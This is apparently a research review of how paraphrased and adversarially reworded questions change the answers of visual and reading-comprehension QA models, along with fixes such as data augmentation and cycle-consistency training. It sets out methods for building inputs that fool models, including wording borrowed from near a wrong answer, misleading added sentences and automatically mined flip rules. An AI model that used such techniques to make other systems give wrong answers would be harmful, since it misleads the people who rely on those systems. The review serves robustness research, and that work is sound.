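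Whitehead and colleagues object that people who see the original question tend to write longer versions of it, often just by adding filler, and sometimes change its meaning. They add that a single rephrasing may change the vocabulary, sentence structure and background knowledge required, so when the answer flips, nobody can tell which change caused it. They were presenting a rival test set, and they support the complaint about filler with examples rather than a count. Shah and colleagues had already answered part of this: nouns, verbs and other parts of speech occur in similar proportions in the original and rephrased questions, so writers did not just add adjectives and adverbs. Filler such as "Does it look like" might not show up in that comparison. But real users also say such things, and a model that changes its answer because of them has a fault worth knowing about. The objection about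 mixed changes is more serious for anyone who wants to find the cause of a flip.

The best evidence that the models caused some of the failures comes from changing a model while keeping the rephrasings the same. Jolly and Kapoor replaced the part of BUTD that processes the question with SBERT, a sentence encoder pretrained on large amounts of text. Accuracy on rephrasings rose from 54.27% to 57.21%, while accuracy on originals fell from 63.13% to 62.50%. The images, rephrasings and reference answers were the same, so at least 2.9 points of BUTD's 8.9-point drop came from how it processed the questions. Similarly, a transformer in *Contrast and Classify* with about the same validation accuracy as BAN had a CS(4) of 52%, about 12 points higher than BAN's published score.

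SBERT still left a gap of 5.3 points between originals and rephrasings. Some of that gap may come from the model's failure to handle unfamiliar wording, and some from rephrasings that slightly change the question's meaning. The published results aren't enough to separate the two.

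## How did reading comprehension models cope with paraphrased SQuAD questions?

Reading comprehension models scored two to four points lower on SQuAD when questions were lightly reworded, a smaller drop than VQA models had on VQA-Rephrasings. Scores fell much further when the rewording used words from near a wrong answer in the passage. BERT, which scores higher than humans on ordinary SQuAD, answered 46 of 56 questions exactly right in their original wording, but only 32 after this kind of rewording.

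Gan and Ng used two test sets, one of mild rephrasings and one of adversarial ones. A neural network wrote the mild rephrasings, and human raters kept 1,062 of them. Gan and Ng wrote the 56 adversarial questions by hand. Both sets leave the passages unchanged.

### Writing the mild set

Gan and Ng trained a transformer network to rephrase one question in several ways. The network takes the question and a "paraphrase suggestion", a word or phrase that the new question should contain. Different suggestions lead to different rephrasings. The network can also copy words directly from the original question.

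About 350,000 training examples came from WikiAnswers, a collection of question pairs, and about 280,000 from the question-and-answer site Quora. The Quora pairs are usually very close in meaning. WikiAnswers is noisier, but it pairs one question with many others, so the network could learn to write a different question for each suggestion. One pair is "what nutrients do green peppers have in them?" and "what nutrients does a green pepper contain?". "Contain" appears only in the second question, so it can serve as the suggestion for turning the first into the second.

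Rephrasing a SQuAD question took four steps:

1. The program listed every phrase of up to six words in the question, leaving out single function words such as "the".
2. It looked up each phrase in PPDB, a database of millions of phrase pairs with similar meanings, and kept replacements with an equivalence score above 0.25 as suggestions.
3. The network wrote new questions from these suggestions.
4. A separate model scored each new question's similarity to the original, and the program kept those above 0.95.

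In one original question, the European Court of Justice "cannot uphold" measures that are "incompatible with what?". One rephrasing changed "incompatible" to "inconsistent", and another changed it to "not compatible". A third replaced "cannot uphold" with "has not been able to uphold", which describes what the court has done rather than what it may do, although the answer in the passage would probably be the same.

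Gan and Ng then had two human raters judge each of 3,000 surviving rephrasings on whether it kept the original meaning and whether its English was fluent. A rephrasing could enter the test set only if both raters accepted its meaning, and each original question could contribute only one. Fluency was not required, and the raters judged only 78.6% of the rephrasings fluent, so some of the lost accuracy may come from awkward English.

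Gan and Ng built their set of paraphrased questions without using any question-answering model. If they had kept only rephrasings that made a model fail, the results would have exaggerated how often ordinary rewording causes errors.

### Results on the mild set

All three models did worse on the rephrasings. The last column converts the exact-match percentages into a number of questions.

| Model | F1, original | F1, rephrased | Exact match, original | Exact match, rephrased | Net loss of exact answers |
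|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.78 | 87.63 | 83.62 | 79.85 | 40 |
| DrQA | 76.25 | 74.25 | 67.33 | 65.25 | 22 |
| BiDAF | 76.85 | 73.51 | 67.80 | 63.84 | 42 |

In one example, a model correctly answered "Second law of thermodynamics" to a question about which law was "associated with" heat exchange in a closed system. When the wording changed to "related to", it answered "nonconservative forces", which is not a law.

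BERT was much more accurate than BiDAF but lost nearly as many exact answers when the questions were paraphrased. The number of questions BERT failed to answer exactly rose from 174 to 214, an increase of 23%, compared with 6% for DrQA.

Gan and Ng call the drops significant but report no statistical test. By a rough check at the usual 5% level, BERT's net loss could plausibly be chance only if at least about 416 of the 1,062 questions had switched between right and wrong, in either direction. That is implausibly many for such small edits, so BERT's loss is almost certainly real, and so is BiDAF's. DrQA's smaller loss could be chance, because about 126 switches, or 12% of the set, would be enough.

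The drops are smaller than the 9 to 12 points that VQA models lost, but this doesn't establish that reading comprehension models were more robust. Writers for VQA-Rephrasings were instructed not to submit very minor tweaks, while Gan and Ng's similarity filter kept only close rewordings.

### Borrowing words from near a wrong answer

For the adversarial set, Gan and Ng looked for passages containing a wrong candidate of the same type as the correct answer, such as another year or person. They then rewrote the question using words found near that candidate, while keeping the question's meaning. The rewrites exploited a known tendency of SQuAD models to pick an answer of the right type from a stretch of text that shares many words with the question.

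One passage says that *Doctor Who* instalments "have been televised since 1963" and that the series was filmed for HDTV starting with a 2009 special. Asked the original question, "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?", the model correctly answered "2009". When Gan and Ng changed the question to "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?", the model answered "1963". The new question still includes "HDTV", which rules out 1963, but it now shares "since" and "been televised" with the text next to that year.

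Results on the 56 questions were much worse:

| Model | F1, original | F1, adversarial | Exact answers, original | Exact answers, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89.31 | 63.18 | 46 | 32 |
| DrQA | 81.02 | 48.94 | 40 | 22 |
| BiDAF | 81.55 | 38.30 | 42 | 17 |

There are only 56 questions, so each one changes the exact-match score by 1.8 percentage points. If they were a random sample of such questions, BERT's true exact-match rate on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 69%.

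The set is still large enough to show that BERT's drop was not just chance. BERT got 10 of the original questions wrong, so at most 10 could have changed from wrong to right. If all 10 did, 24 must have changed from right to wrong, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. If fewer than 10 changed from wrong to right, chance is an even less likely explanation.

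The set can't show how often people ask questions like these, because Gan and Ng searched for passages where this kind of rephrasing would work and don't report how many they read to find 56. They had independent raters check the meaning of the rephrasings in the mild set, but don't report doing so for these.

Some of the drop may come from heavier rewording rather than from the borrowed words. The *Doctor Who* question changed in several places, while a mild rephrasing often replaces a single phrase. Heavier rewording is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since BiDAF lost 43 F1 points here and about 3 on the mild set. A good control would reword the same 56 questions just as heavily without borrowing words from near a wrong answer.

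### Retraining on generated rephrasings

Gan and Ng suspected that SQuAD's training questions were not worded in enough different ways. They used their network to rephrase training questions, added 25,000 of the paraphrases to the original training data, an increase of about 29%, and retrained all three models. They lowered the similarity threshold to 0.9 to get more variety, and nobody checked the paraphrases by hand, so some were probably paired with the wrong answer.

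For the adversarial set, Gan and Ng retrained the models separately on a different 25,000 rephrasings. A program found names, dates and other entities in the passage that were of the same type as the correct answer, then gave the network phrases from the surrounding sentences as suggestions. This automated the method they had used by hand. The similarity threshold was lower still, at 0.83, because borrowed words can differ a lot from those they replace.

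The table gives F1 scores before and after each retraining. The last two columns give the scores on SQuAD's full development set.

| Model | Test set | Before | After | Ordinary SQuAD, before | Ordinary SQuAD, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Mild | 87.63 | 88.62 | 91.00 | 90.88 |
| DrQA | Mild | 74.25 | 75.00 | 78.38 | 77.86 |
| BiDAF | Mild | 73.51 | 75.94 | 77.46 | 77.10 |
| BERT | Adversarial | 63.18 | 73.85 | 91.00 | 90.49 |
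| DrQA | Adversarial | 48.94 | 49.86 | 78.38 | 77.45 |
| BiDAF | Adversarial | 38.30 | 47.49 | 77.46 | 76.19 |

On the mild set, BERT regained 11 of the 40 exact answers it had lost, and BiDAF regained 25 of 42. DrQA regained all 22, although its F1 score recovered less than half of its drop. On the adversarial set, BERT gained seven exact answers, BiDAF five and DrQA one. That set has only 56 questions, so even a gain of seven could be due to chance, but all three models improved, as expected.

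The models lost 0.1 to 0.5 points on ordinary SQuAD after the mild retraining and 0.5 to 1.3 after the adversarial retraining. Whether the adversarial retraining is worthwhile depends on how common adversarial questions are. BiDAF gained 9.19 points on them and lost 1.27 on ordinary questions, so its overall score would improve only if they made up more than about 12% of what people ask. The break-even share is about 5% for BERT and about half for DrQA.

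Gan and Ng didn't test either retrained model on the other test set, so it isn't known whether training on mild rephrasings also protects against borrowed words. They also didn't report how the retrained models did on the original test questions, so it's hard to say how much of the gap between wordings remained.

*Ask me in your own words* adds crowd workers' rephrasings to the questions in decaNLP, a benchmark that turns ten language tasks into question answering. Training on these rephrasings made two models, MQAN and T5, more robust to rephrasing, and on some tasks it also raised their scores on the original questions.

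### Making the model's representations less sensitive

A model converts a question into vectors before answering it, so one might expect a robust model to give similar vectors to two wordings of the same question. Alting von Geusau and Bloem (2021) checked for this similarity in *Evaluating the Robustness of Question-Answering Models to Paraphrased Questions*. They built Para-SQuAD, a set of question pairs based on SQuAD's development questions, where the questions in each pair have similar meanings but different sentence structures.

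Alting von Geusau and Bloem plotted the vectors that models such as BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet produced for these questions. They concluded that every model except BERT struggled to recognise the rephrasings. The models also performed worse when tested on an existing set of rephrased questions.

A model can answer two questions differently even when their vectors are similar. BERT did best in this comparison, yet Gan and Ng's BERT lost 3 F1 points on mild rephrasings and 26 on adversarial ones. A vector for the whole question may capture its general topic but miss how one word affects the match with the passage.

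Xu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering*, trained BERT to be less sensitive to individual words. Their method, ESC, selects about one word in ten at random and replaces its vector $e_i$ with the average of the vectors of the four most similar words in the vocabulary:

$$e_i'=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j\in V_i}e_j .$$

Here $V_i$ is the set of those four words. The model processes the original text and the altered text in parallel. Its training loss is

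$$L=L_{\text{span}}+\frac{1}{3}\sum_{l\in S}\lVert C_l-C_l'\rVert^2 ,$$

where $L_{\text{span}}$ penalises wrong answers to the original text. $C_l$ and $C_l'$ are the outputs of the attention step in layer $l$ for the original and altered text, and $S$ is a random choice of three layers. The second term is small when swapping a word for its near-synonyms barely changes how the model represents the text.

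Xu and colleagues tested the method on both of Gan and Ng's sets, which they call Para-Q (mild) and Adv-Q (adversarial). They altered only the question, only the passage, or both. The table gives F1 scores and leaves out the passage-only version.

| Model | Para-Q, original | Para-Q, rephrased | Gap | Adv-Q, original | Adv-Q, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 88.0 | 85.3 | 2.7 | 88.9 | 56.6 |
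| with ESC on questions | 88.0 | 86.2 | 1.8 | 89.4 | 65.5 |
| with ESC on both | 88.9 | 86.3 | 2.6 | 88.5 | 60.8 |
| BERT large | 93.3 | 91.0 | 2.3 | 92.5 | 79.6 |
| with ESC on questions | 93.6 | 91.3 | 2.3 | 91.1 | 78.0 |
| with ESC on both | 93.2 | 91.5 | 1.7 | 92.8 | 80.9 |

With the smaller BERT, the full version gained 1.0 point on Para-Q, the result Xu and colleagues emphasise, and 0.9 points on the original wordings, so the model became more accurate overall but the gap hardly changed. Altering only the question improved robustness more, cutting the gap by a third without changing the score on the originals. With the larger BERT, altering only the question left the gap at 2.3 points, while the passage-only version cut it to 1.8 and the full version to 1.7. Differences this small could easily come from random variation between training runs.

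On Adv-Q, the full version with the smaller BERT gained 4.2 F1 points but gave only one more exact answer. With the larger BERT, it gave no more exact answers. Xu and colleagues warn that scores on this set fluctuate because it has only 56 questions.

### Larger models and the adversarial set

Using a larger BERT helped far more than ESC did, raising the Adv-Q score from 56.6 to 79.6 and exact answers from 29 to 42.

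Larger models did better still. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, fine-tuned 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters on SQuAD. The best F1 was 92.6 on the mild set and 85.9 on the adversarial set. They also tested Mistral-7B, a general-purpose language model, with eight worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. It scored 76.5 on the adversarial set.

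The next table lists the models in order of their F1 on ordinary SQuAD.

| Model | Tested by | Ordinary SQuAD | Adversarial set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | Gan and Ng | 77.5 | 38.3 |
| DrQA | Gan and Ng | 78.4 | 48.9 |
| Mistral-7B, eight examples | Gupta and colleagues | 84.0 | 76.5 |
| BERT base | Xu and colleagues | 87.3 | 56.6 |
| BERT | Gan and Ng | 91.0 | 63.2 |
| BERT large | Xu and colleagues | 93.3 | 79.6 |
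| Best fine-tuned model | Gupta and colleagues | 94.0 | 85.9 |

Among the models trained on SQuAD, the adversarial score always rises with the ordinary score, and much faster. From Gan and Ng's BERT to the best fine-tuned model, the ordinary score rose by 3 points and the adversarial score by almost 23. The last row somewhat overstates adversarial performance, because it gives the best result among many models on a small set.

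Mistral was an exception, scoring 7 points below Gan and Ng's BERT on ordinary SQuAD but 13 points above it on the adversarial questions. This may be because Mistral had not been fine-tuned on SQuAD's training questions, so it had less opportunity to learn the word-matching shortcut that the adversarial set exploits. Its lower ordinary score may also partly reflect answer format, since F1 penalises extra words even when the answer is right. The 13-point difference amounts to only about seven or eight questions, so it is only suggestive.

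The best fine-tuned model had little trouble with the mild set, scoring only 1.4 points lower than on ordinary SQuAD. It still scored 8.1 points lower on the adversarial set, the equivalent of getting four or five questions completely wrong. Both comparisons use all of ordinary SQuAD rather than the original wordings of the same questions, so some of the difference may come from question difficulty.

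Gupta and colleagues did not test the largest models or proprietary ones, and their results are three years old. SQuAD and both of Gan and Ng's sets have been public since 2019, so newer models may have seen them in training, and good scores today would be harder to interpret.

### Recent tests of rephrased benchmark questions

Recent studies of language models mostly reword questions from general benchmarks, many of them multiple-choice. These questions usually have no passage to search, so they test a different skill from SQuAD and provide little evidence about the effect of borrowing words from the passage. The studies do show how the methods have changed since 2019.

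Paraphrase tests have become larger. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five rewordings each for almost all of 53,966 questions, about 270,000 in total. Checking that many by hand would be impractical, so it is hard to know how many answers changed because a rewording changed the question's meaning.

A model might also do better on questions written in its own style. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) describes a design that avoids this by always using a model from one family to reword the question and a model from another to answer it. The answer options stay the same, so a change of answer can't come from rewording them.

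*RoParQ* (2025), a benchmark of rephrased multiple-choice questions, includes only questions whose different wordings a judge model answered inconsistently. This selects difficult cases, which are useful for comparing models or training them to answer consistently, but it makes the failure rate higher than it would be on randomly chosen questions. Gan and Ng took the opposite approach with their mild set.

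In multiple-choice tests, the wording of the answers matters too. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) studies models that choose the option with the highest probability. With the original options, a one-billion-parameter model scored 33.3% in English and 30.9% in Spanish. With rephrased options, the scores rose slightly and the gap between the languages shrank from about 2.5 points to 0.5 or less. When only the correct option had rephrasings, the score rose to 62–71%, probably because the extra wordings gave that option more chances to be chosen. A low score can therefore reflect the phrasing of the options rather than poor comprehension. SQuAD largely avoids this problem because the answer's wording comes from the passage.

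## Which small rephrasings flip answers, and why?

Changing "What color" to "Which color", or adding a second question mark, can turn a model's right answer into a wrong one. Ribeiro and colleagues built a program that finds such edits and measured how many answers each one flips. Other experiments, mostly from 2016 to 2018, found that models relied heavily on a few words, often words with little meaning, and on overlap between the question and the passage. This helps explain why a harmless edit to one of those words can flip the answer, while an edit that changes the question's meaning may have no effect.

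### From single flips to general rules

The method needs only a model's answers, not its internal workings. It has six steps:

1. Translation models turn a correctly answered question into Portuguese and French and back into English, producing many candidate rephrasings. This is back-translation.
2. The program scores how close each candidate is in meaning to the original.
3. It puts the close candidates to the model and keeps those that change the answer.
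4. It turns each successful edit into search-and-replace rules that could apply to other questions.
5. It discards rules that often change the meaning, then picks a small set that flips many different answers.
6. People review the rules and reject any that don't preserve the meaning.

The score for a rephrasing $x'$ of a question $x$ is

$$S(x,x')=\min\left(1,\ \frac{P(x'\mid x)}{P(x\mid x)}\right),$$

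where $P(x'\mid x)$ is the probability that back-translating $x$ gives $x'$. The division matters because a question with many good rephrasings spreads its probability among them, which would make each one look poor. Ribeiro and colleagues used crowd workers' judgments to set the cut-off at 0.0008, so a rephrasing can pass even if it is 1,250 times less likely than getting the original question back.

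As an example of step 4, suppose that changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" flips an answer. The program generates the candidate rules "What → Which", "What color → Which color" and, using parts of speech, "What NOUN → Which NOUN". It discards the first rule, which would also turn "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?". The program keeps a rule only if it classifies at least 90% of the rule's rewritten questions as equivalent to the originals.

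The table gives example rules for BiDAF, the SQuAD model, and for an image model from Visual7W. Visual7W is a multiple-choice dataset with four options per question, so the image model's results don't transfer directly to VQA v2.0.

| Task | Rule | Example after the change | Answer before and after | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | ? → ?? | How long is the Rhine?? | 1,230 km; more than 1,050,000 | 3% |
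| SQuAD | What is → What's | What's the NASUWT? | Trade unions; Teachers in Wales | 2% |
| SQuAD | What → So what, before a verb | So what is a new trend in teaching? | Co-teaching; educational institutions | 2% |
| SQuAD | What → And what, before a past-tense verb | And what did Tesla develop in 1887? | an induction motor; laboratory | 2% |
| SQuAD | What NOUN → Which NOUN | Which resource was mined in the Newcastle area? | coal; wool | 1% |
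| Images | What NOUN → Which NOUN | Which color is the jet? | Gray; White | 3.9% |
| Images | Who is → Who's, What has → What's | Who's holding the baby? | Woman; Man | 3.3% |
| Images | color → colour | What colour is the tray? | Pink; Green | 2.2% |
| Images | Where is → Where's, How is → How's | Where's the jet? | Sky; Airport | 2.1% |

Each flip rate is the share of all correctly answered questions, including those the rule doesn't apply to, that the rule makes wrong. Almost every question ends in a question mark, but only some contain "color", so switching to the British spelling must flip well over 2.2% of those that do. Together, the four image rules flip more than 10% of correct answers. The program searched for harmful rules, so these figures don't estimate how often a typical rephrasing causes an error.

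### People against the program

Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with graduate-level training in machine learning or language processing to write up to ten rules each for the image model. The experts could test their rules on the validation questions and immediately see how many answers flipped. The rules they wrote flipped 3.0% of correct answers. Each expert then reviewed 20 generated rules, and the ones they accepted, again up to ten, flipped 14.2%. Reviewing took about 10 minutes, compared with 17 for writing.

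The review was necessary because the experts accepted, on average, only 8.7 of the 20 rules that had passed the automatic check. One rejected rule replaced "on" with "in", which turns "What is on?" into "What is in?".

People did better when they worked on one question at a time. In a separate study, crowd workers had ten attempts to reword a question so that the image model's answer changed. They succeeded, with a rephrasing that other workers accepted as equivalent, in 101 of 300 trials, compared with 108 for the program's top-scoring candidate. When people chose from the program's five best candidates, the figure rose to 135. The program's rephrasings differed from the originals by an average of 6 characters, and the workers' by 18. Workers also used the picture, which the program can't do because it works only with the text. For instance, they expanded "How many suitcases?" to "How many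 suitcases are sitting on the shelf?".

To fix the image model, Ribeiro and colleagues applied the four rules in the table to its training questions and retrained it on both the original and altered questions. Its error rate fell from 12.6% to 1.4% on correctly answered validation questions altered by the same rules. Its error rate on ordinary questions rose from 44.4% to 45.7%, a change they found was not statistically significant. They didn't test the retrained model on rules left out of training, and they ran neither the expert comparison nor the retraining on SQuAD.

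### Matching question words to passage words

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a misleading sentence to the end of each SQuAD passage to test the word-matching shortcut that Gan and Ng's adversarial questions exploit.

For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", their program replaced "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign", then added the fake answer "Central Park" to produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." The sentence resembles the question but doesn't answer it. Crowd workers corrected the grammar of such sentences and removed any that contradicted the right answer.

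Adding a sentence to the passage cut the average F1 of sixteen models from 75.4 to 36.4 when the most damaging of up to five sentences was used for each question. With one sentence chosen at random, the average still fell to 46.6, while human F1 fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. When one of the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely went from right to wrong, it took its new answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

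Two further tests on those four models help isolate the effect of shared words. In both, a program added ten words of gibberish, choosing whichever words hurt the model most. Average F1 fell to 6.7 when the program could use both question words and common words, and to 46.1 when it could use only common words. Question words therefore made the gibberish much more damaging, but word matching can't explain the whole effect, because 46.1 is still about 30 points below normal.

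These experiments changed the passage rather than the question, so Gan and Ng's rephrased questions test more directly whether the shortcut makes rephrasings risky.

Jia and Liang's retraining results are a reason for caution about tests like Ribeiro and colleagues' retraining. They trained BiDAF on passages with a misleading sentence added at the end, and its F1 on such passages rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the misleading sentence to the start and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original model. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers.

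### Answering from half the question

In VQA, the first words of a question may determine a model's answer, even when the important words come later. In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) tested three models on progressively longer excerpts from the beginning of each question. Given only the first half, the models gave the same answer as they did to the full question 40%, 49% and 45% of the time. Their accuracy on half-questions was 67% to 74% of their accuracy on full questions.

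Given a picture and only the words "How many", one model answered "2". It kept that answer through the rest of the question, "How many different directions are the benches facing?", although the correct answer was 3.

Settling on an answer before the end of a question can sometimes be reasonable. The first half may contain all the information a person needs, and in the first VQA dataset the opening words were a good guide to the answer. Agrawal and colleagues point out that training rewards models for picking up such patterns. The models did use the second half of the question, since it changed their answers more than half the time.

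When Agrawal and colleagues deleted one part of speech at a time, removing question words such as "what" changed the most answers, and removing pronouns changed the fewest. This is consistent with Ribeiro and colleagues' rules, since seven of the nine in the table alter the start of the question. But questions resemble one another most at the start, so a program searching for widely applicable rules would tend to find them there anyway. A better test would make equally large edits at the beginning and end of the same questions and compare the flip rates.

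### Relying on uninformative words

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, measured how much each word contributed to an answer. They used integrated gradients, a method that starts from an empty question and moves gradually to the real one, adding up each word's effect along the way. If $F$ is the probability of the model's answer, $x$ the real question and $x'$ the empty one, the contribution of word $i$ is

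$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The contributions add up to the difference between the answer's probability with the real question and its probability with no question.

In a VQA model with 61.1% accuracy, the words that contributed most to the answers were often general ones such as "what", "how" and "there", while nouns often contributed little. The model correctly answered "very" to "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", but it gave the same answer to "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building".

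In their most striking result, the model kept more than half of its accuracy when they deleted every word except "color" from all the questions. Much of that accuracy came from the picture and from common answers rather than from the word "color", since the model kept 44.3% of its accuracy with no question at all. That is about 27% of answers right, slightly less than the 29.66% that the baseline in the original VQA paper got by always answering "yes".

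The prefix experiment is more informative about rephrasing. Mudrakarta and colleagues prefixed every question with phrases that add nothing to its meaning. Some of these phrases contained words the model weighted heavily, and others did not.

| Phrase added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1% |
| what is the answer to | 31.7% |
| in not many words | 32.5% |
| in not a lot of words | 35.5% |
| answer this for me | 49.8% |
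| tell me | 51.3% |
| answer this | 55.7% |

"In not many words" and "answer this for me" are both four words long, but the first lowered the model's accuracy by 28.6 points and the second by 11.3. The choice of words therefore matters, not just the length, as the contribution scores predicted. Accuracy falls to 19% if a question counts as correct only when the model answers it correctly with each of the first three phrases.

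The same model's answers often stayed the same after changes that should have mattered. Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun, such as "childhood" or "copyrights". The model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. They chose nouns that usually contributed little to the model's answers, so other nouns might have changed more of them.

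### Deleting most of the question

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, looked for the shortest version of a question that left the answer unchanged. They defined the importance of word $x_i$ as the drop in the model's confidence when they removed it:

$$g(x_i\mid x)=f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x_{-i}).$$

Here $f(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the original answer $y$, and $x_{-i}$ is the question without its $i$-th word. Their program kept removing low-importance words as long as the answer stayed the same.

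The remaining fragments averaged 2.27 words for DrQA on SQuAD and 2.30 for a VQA model with the same architecture as the one Mudrakarta and colleagues studied. When "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", DrQA's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. When people saw the fragments instead of whole questions, their F1 on SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 31.7 and their VQA accuracy fell from 76.1% to 40.6%.

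The deleted words may still matter even when the remaining fragment preserves the answer. The program chose deletions that kept the answer the same, and other deletions of the same length might have changed it. The order of deletion can still be revealing. In "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the program deleted "Broncos" first. The passage named different practice sites for the Broncos and the Panthers, so the question has no clear answer without that word.

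Feng and colleagues blamed overconfidence, meaning that ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be unsure when a question makes no sense. They retrained the models to spread probability more evenly over possible answers when given a fragment of a question. The average fragment grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words on SQuAD, but only from 2.30 to 2.87 on VQA. Accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed.

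Later results cast doubt on this explanation. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, repeated the experiment with BERT and XLNet, pretrained models whose confidence should be better calibrated. SQuAD questions still shrank from an average of 11.5 words to 2.3 with BERT and 2.7 with XLNet. BERT was more confident on the shortened question than on the full one in 85% of cases.

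Longpre and colleagues also found that fragments made with a model trained on one dataset often worked for a model trained on another. On average, the fragments recovered 46.6% of the performance lost when random deletion shortened the questions to the same length. They therefore contain some useful information, even if people can't use it. Penalising confidence on fragments didn't make models more robust overall. Average F1 on passages with Jia and Liang's misleading sentences fell by 0.6 points, although it rose by 3.1 for the model trained on SQuAD.

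### How one model can have both faults

Jia and Liang call a model "overly sensitive" if its answer changes when the meaning stays the same, and "overly stable" if its answer stays the same when the meaning changes. Mudrakarta and colleagues found both problems in one VQA model. Adding "in not many words" to questions nearly halved its accuracy, yet replacing the subject of a question usually did not change its answer.

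A model can have both faults at once because it can give a lot of weight to some words and very little to others. For example, a model might choose between "pink" and "green" by adding up a score for each part of the input and answering "pink" if the total is positive. For "What color is the tray?", the picture might contribute 0.5, "what" 1.0, "color" 0.3 and "tray" 0.1. The total is 1.9, so the model answers "pink".

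Suppose "which" contributes −1.0. Replacing "what" with "which" lowers the total to −0.1, and the answer flips to "green" although the question means the same thing. If "jet" contributes −0.1, replacing "tray" with "jet" gives a total of 1.7, so the answer stays "pink" although the question is now about a different object.

In real networks, a word's contribution depends on the other words around it. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after the program deleted a single other word. Contribution scores for the original wording are therefore only a rough guide to the effect of a larger rewording.

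Other work on reading comprehension also treats these as separate faults. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) searched for changes to a question's meaning that left the model's answer the same but increased the model's confidence in it. *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese benchmark, tests the same models for both faults. Their scores fell significantly on the questions designed to expose excessive stability, but fell less on the rephrased ones.

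Newer models can also be consistent under some changes to a question but not others. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), three vision-language models gave the same answer to all eight wordings of a color question about 82% of the time. But when the researchers changed a question from which object was larger to which was smaller, agreement was 48–54%, close to chance. They took this as a sign that the models were matching keywords rather than comparing sizes.

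Training a model to give the same answer when a question is reworded could make it less likely to change its answer when the question's meaning changes. A test of such training should include both edits that preserve the meaning and edits that change it.

### Which causes have researchers tested directly?

The experiments above changed a model's input and observed its answer, so they establish that particular words affected particular answers. They provide less direct evidence about why ordinary rephrasings flip answers. The empty prefixes added uninformative words without changing the question's meaning, so they directly test whether models rely on such words. The half-questions and fragments didn't preserve the meaning, so their connection to rephrasing is an inference.

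Gaps in the training data are another likely cause. Ribeiro and colleagues note that Visual7W has no training questions beginning with "Which", and they suspect that "colour" causes errors because the data came from Americans. Adding the missing wordings to the training data removed most of the errors, which supports this explanation. However, the same retraining also covered contractions, and the results don't separate the four rules.

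Agrawal and colleagues also found that, across the whole VQA dataset, two of their three models were less accurate on examples less similar to the training data, with correlations of about −0.4. For the third and most accurate model, the correlation was only −0.14 and not significant. This evidence is weaker because unusual questions may also be harder.

Explanations based on a model's visual attention are also mostly inferences. Shah and colleagues' attention maps show that a model sometimes focused on a different part of the picture after a rephrasing, but this shift could accompany a changed answer without causing it. *Tinted Frames* (2026) proposes that the form of a question changes a vision-language model's visual attention, which then changes the answer. It also presents a method for correcting the attention, which comes closer to testing the cause than attention maps do.

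*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) suggests that equivalent questions activate different internal patterns in language models, but presents this mechanism as likely rather than tested. *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering* (2025) finds that adding irrelevant details to questions usually lowers three vision-language models' scores, and says the reason is still unclear.

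*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) looks for the causes of flips inside MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. Only 0.16% of question pairs in the standard test data flipped, so the researchers collected pairs that reliably produced different yes/no answers. They looked for internal features that differed between the two wordings, then used activation patching, which replaces internal values from one run of a model with values from another. If replacing a feature's value changes the answer, that is direct evidence that the feature helped cause the flip.

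## How does cycle-consistency training work?

Gan and Ng, like Ribeiro and colleagues, made models more robust by adding reworded questions to the training data. Cycle-consistency training also adds new wordings, but a second network writes them while the VQA model is learning. The VQA model answers a question, the second network generates a new question from that answer, and the VQA model must answer the new question correctly too. When Shah and colleagues trained three VQA models this way, the share of questions the models got right in all four wordings rose by 5 to 8 points, but accuracy on the rephrasings rose by only about 1 point.

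### One training example

One picture among Shah and colleagues' examples shows a red door and a blue suitcase. Suppose a training question about it is "What color is the door?", with the correct answer "red". The example goes through three steps, with invented probabilities:

1. The VQA model takes the image and the question and gives every answer in its fixed list a probability. "Red" gets 0.7 and "brown" gets 0.2.
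2. The question generator takes those probabilities, together with features of the image regions that the VQA model attended to. It writes "What is the color of the door?"
3. The same VQA model answers the new question about the same image. This time "red" gets only 0.4.

The generator really did write both of these wordings for the answer "red".

In the generator, one linear layer turns the answer probabilities into a vector of 300 numbers, and another does the same for the image features. The generator adds the two vectors and random noise, then passes the sum to an LSTM, a recurrent network that generates the question one word at a time. Because of the noise, the same image and answer can lead to different questions.

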